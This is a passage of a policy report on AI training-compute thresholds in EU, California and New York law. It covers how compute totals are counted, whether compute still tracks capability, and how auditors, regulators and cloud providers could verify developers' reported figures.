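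The interpretation of OpenAI's curve remains open. In METR's analysis, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, a sevenfold speed-up with an uncertainty range of about four to ten times. Progress on measures of the models' overall capabilities did not speed up as much. If OpenAI had simply started training much larger models, one would expect both loss and overall capabilities to improve faster.

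Some readers still think larger runs explain much of the change. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem around March 2026. According to gw, OpenAI could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, and use chips it couldn't exploit before, in several runs of increasing size. gw presents this as the leading explanation, but not as certain. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes instead thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of compute.

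On 5 December 2026, METR proposed another explanation for the mismatch between loss and capabilities. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most capability tests let it work through a problem in a long answer. A model could therefore improve much more at the first than at the second. METR describes this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If correct, the hypothesis would explain why the two measures diverged, but not whether OpenAI achieved the lower loss with larger runs, better methods or both.

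## What must developers report by law, and who could check it?

The European Union, California and New York all have laws that apply once a model's training compute passes a set amount. None of them requires the developer to publish the figure. Only the EU requires developers to report it, and they report it to the regulator in confidence.

### The EU: a number for the regulator

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

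Developers usually know early whether a model's training compute will reach the threshold, because they have to reserve the chips. The European Commission therefore asks them, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in development or use.

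The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer calculated it. Developers can calculate it from the model's design or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. The result must, in the developer's own best judgement, be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that calculates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, without breaking the guidelines.

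Under a separate duty that applies to smaller models, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation. Erben and colleagues note that this must include the training compute, training time and energy use. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask for the documentation, but the public gets only a summary of the training data.

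The reporting rules have two large gaps. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip the documentation if the model stays below the systemic-risk threshold, so an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may need no compute record. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate, 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, which is a serious penalty for a false figure if someone can show that it is false.

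### California and New York: a threshold without a number

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes.

Developers must publish a report on each new model above the threshold, including details such as its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Neither document has to state the training compute.

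New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version combined the 10^26 threshold with a test of $100 million in computing costs. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and replaced the cost test with the same $500 million revenue test. The amended law doesn't require a compute figure either.

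Dropping the cost test avoided some of the problems that make published training costs hard to compare. Erben and colleagues considered such a test for the EU and thought it would be harder to apply than a compute threshold, because nobody has settled whether the cost includes salaries and experiments. Prices also change. A 2024 estimate they cite puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, but at the H100 rental price of October 2026 and 40 per cent utilisation, the same computation would cost $19 million.

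In both states, developers decide for themselves whether a model is above the threshold. A developer that estimates its model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train doesn't have to show anyone the calculation. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so California's law would not require a report on them, although Anthropic can still publish one.

### What goes into the total?

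The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission as outside experts, suggested two questions for deciding everything else:

1. Does the computation directly change the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create training material that depends on the model's current state?

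If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, illustrates the second question. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from that move took 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the learning would leave out more than 99 per cent of the computation. The search counts because the positions it produced were useful mainly to that program at that stage of its training.

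The same test excludes synthetic data that a developer could reuse for another model. Here the Commission's guidelines are stricter:

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Count, including discarded examples, unless the data is public |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a "teacher" model | Leave out | Leave out |
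| Training a model that scores answers | Usually leave out | Leave out |
| Joining finished models as the expert sub-networks of a new one | Count only the largest | Add them all up |

The difference in the last row can change a total tenfold. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one model with ten expert sub-networks, the total is 10^25 by one rule and 10^26 by the other. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule could help developers hide compute, but they saw no sign in 2025 that anyone was doing so. If a developer merges models by averaging their parameters, Erben and colleagues would instead add up the compute used to train each model, counting a shared starting model only once.

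Synthetic data can also move a model across the EU threshold. Suppose a developer does the following:

- It pretrains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 22 trillion tokens, which takes 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.
- It spends another 1.0 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning.
- Some of the pretraining text comes from a larger model with 100 billion active parameters. That model wrote 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept 2 trillion. Writing takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, so this took 2.0 × 10^24.
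- It abandons one run after 2.0 × 10^24.
- Training the larger model had taken 1.5 × 10^25.

| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 8.9 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus the synthetic text it kept | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus the synthetic text it discarded (the Commission's rule) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Everything, including the abandoned run and the larger model | 2.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

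The amount of synthetic data here is high but realistic. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25 per cent as much compute as pretraining, the same proportion as in this example.

The developer could also get back below the threshold by putting its synthetic data online, since the guidelines exempt publicly accessible data. The Commission reasons that developers may be unable to tell synthetic data apart from other public text. That makes sense for data someone else published, but a developer knows which data it generated itself.

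The first three totals are so close to the threshold that the permitted 30 per cent error could put any of them on either side. The Commission lets developers calculate the total from either the model or the hardware. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to do both and use the geometric mean of the results, which would reduce the effect of the choice of method.

### Is compute still a good measure of capability?

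Legislators want to identify the models that could do the most harm, so they use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. It is practical because developers know it before training starts and a high threshold exempts small companies. But developers have found ways to make models much more capable with little additional compute.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, whose additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 50 per cent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each answer, which uses compute that a training threshold doesn't count.

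The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thought this training had taken a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model, V3. By DeepSeek's later figures, it took less than 4 per cent as many GPU-hours as the pretraining. If those figures are right, a developer could keep a model well below a compute threshold and still improve it greatly.

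Distillation has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A threshold that leaves out the teacher's compute treats such a student as a small model. Software tools, such as those that let a model run code and search files, can make it more useful without further training.

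General efficiency gains also weaken a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, it falls tenfold in about 20 months. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP to train at the start of 2025 would then take 10^25 FLOP by autumn 2026.

Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. It suggests combining them with tests of what models can do, or regulating developers as organisations so that less depends on each model's compute total. The AI Act already allows some of this, because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

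### Should the threshold be 10^25 or 10^26?

Anthropic's proposal to lower a 10^26 threshold to 10^25 would bring more of the company's own models under regulation. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, the change would offset roughly 20 months of gains, so lawmakers might have to lower the threshold again in 2028.

In 2025 Erben and colleagues gave the EU the opposite advice, to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The lower threshold would also catch older models that probably pose little risk, and regulators have too few specialists to examine them all. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by August 2026 were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to about 2,000.

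They also objected to the cost to smaller companies and research groups. This objection is weaker in California and New York, where many of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Lowering the compute threshold there would mainly bring in more models from large companies.

Erben and colleagues assumed that frontier training runs would keep growing faster than efficiency improved, so the most capable models would also be the largest. Anthropic's statement that some of its models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP is evidence against this. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed those models, but 10^25 would probably have caught at least some of them. Current evidence suggests that the lower threshold is better for finding capable models, if regulators can handle the larger number of models it would cover.

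A threshold could also move automatically. For example, Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. But regulators would need to know how large that run was. Our World in Data's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and an error of up to a factor of ten in either direction would put the threshold anywhere from 9 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

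### Who could check a figure?

Four groups could plausibly check a developer's compute figure, and they would have access to different records:

| Who | What they could see | Main limitation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditors | Invoices, contracts and chip purchases | Totals for the company, not for each model | They already audit annual accounts |
| A regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Documents it requests from the developer | The developer wrote the documents | Full powers since August 2026 |
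| Evaluators working inside the company | Internal data and staff | The company controls access and publication | METR has done this at Anthropic |
| Cloud providers | Each customer's use of chips | They may not know what a job was for | They keep records for billing; giving them to regulators is a proposal |

None of these checks has yet given the public an independently confirmed compute figure for a leading model.

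Financial auditors have legal duties and long experience, and they are good at establishing what a company paid, but a training run can be too small for them to notice. At rental prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An auditor could approve the total without knowing whether the company had done one such run or three.

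Regulators can compare several figures that should agree. Erben and colleagues suggest that the AI Office calculate compute from the model's design, from the chips and from the electricity used. In the 1,000-chip example at the start of this report, about 10^24 FLOP took a million kilowatt-hours, so a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s should take around 10 million. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 40 million kilowatt-hours would need to explain why it used more than four times the expected electricity.

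These comparisons catch careless errors more easily than deliberate ones. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. They acknowledge that the method can't detect fraud when the developer supplies all the numbers. To detect that kind of fraud, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware.

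They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could point to hidden training, but it would also cast suspicion on the most efficient developers.

Evaluators working inside a company can ask follow-up questions, so they are harder to mislead with tidy documents, but they depend on the company. METR, for example, saw Anthropic's compute data but needed its approval to publish non-public details. Company funding can raise the same concern. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that METR's investigation of a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI tokens that OpenAI paid for. She also reported that California had passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could set standards for independence, but only if the rules also cover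 who pays for the verifiers' work.

Cloud providers could check a developer's figures independently, because they record how many chips each customer uses and for how long so that they can bill for them. A large group of closely connected chips running for weeks is a strong sign of a training run. These records would work well for checking a developer that rents all its chips from one provider, but less well if the developer uses several providers, owns its data centres or, like Google, is itself the cloud company. The EU also has a jurisdiction problem, since about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud provider for records to prove their figures.

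It is harder to find a run that the developer never reported. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in three days. A register of such clusters would show who could do a very large run. It would have missed DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, which could still reach 10^25 FLOP in under five months. Employees may be the best source of information about such a run, and EU law protects those who report breaches of the AI Act.

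### A proposal for audited compute accounts

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, proposed that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing and have an outside auditor check it. They call this Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. They want to slow AI development and think that a company's promise to do so is worth little unless others can check where its chips are working. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out four steps:

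1. **Log.** The company records every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and who or what started it. For research jobs, it also records the code and datasets.
2. **Classify.** It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI systems and staff then separate work that could make models more capable from everything else, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
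3. **Publish.** It releases the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from those it classified as not improving capabilities.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their made-up example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for research that improves capabilities and 19 per cent for serving customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also produces material that the company trains on. Checks for misuse take 4 per cent, other research takes another 4 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle.

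Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor would have two jobs. The first is to confirm that the visible computing matches the published totals, and the second is to make sure that the company has no computing outside the auditor's view. Even a perfect check of the log would be of little use if a company could rent another cluster and leave it out.

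Dean and Larsen don't think the four basic steps would be enough against a company with a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even in that case. This figure is their own estimate, and no company has yet tested it. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

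An error of 6 per cent would be small for judging a company's overall priorities but large for checking a single model. If the 6 per cent refers to all the company's compute, the error would have equalled about $600 million of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP each at rental prices.

Companies could also misclassify their research. Much research makes models both safer and more capable, and Dean and Larsen admit that they can't sharply define the boundary between safety and capabilities research. They would count mixed work as capabilities research, but the company would still be the first to judge each project.

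One proposal for discouraging false reporting is that companies first put the disclosures in the risk plans that California's SB 53 already requires, then later move them to documents that carry stronger legal liability, such as financial reports. The chief executive and board would then have a personal interest in getting the totals right.

The published totals would not include the training compute of any particular model, so the log behind them would be more useful for checking it. An auditor could use the log to add up the GPU-hours of a final run, compare the sum with the developer's public figure, and look for earlier attempts that failed. For DeepSeek's R1, this would show whether the figure of 147,000 GPU-hours covers every stage of training.

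It will take longer to develop a way to check that nothing is missing from the log. Erben and colleagues describe chips that would record their own activity for inspectors, but wrote in 2025 that the technology wasn't available. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, found that technical tools for verifying what chips are doing were still not ready in December 2026. For now, an auditor looking for hidden computing would have to rely on purchase records, electricity bills and visits to data centres.
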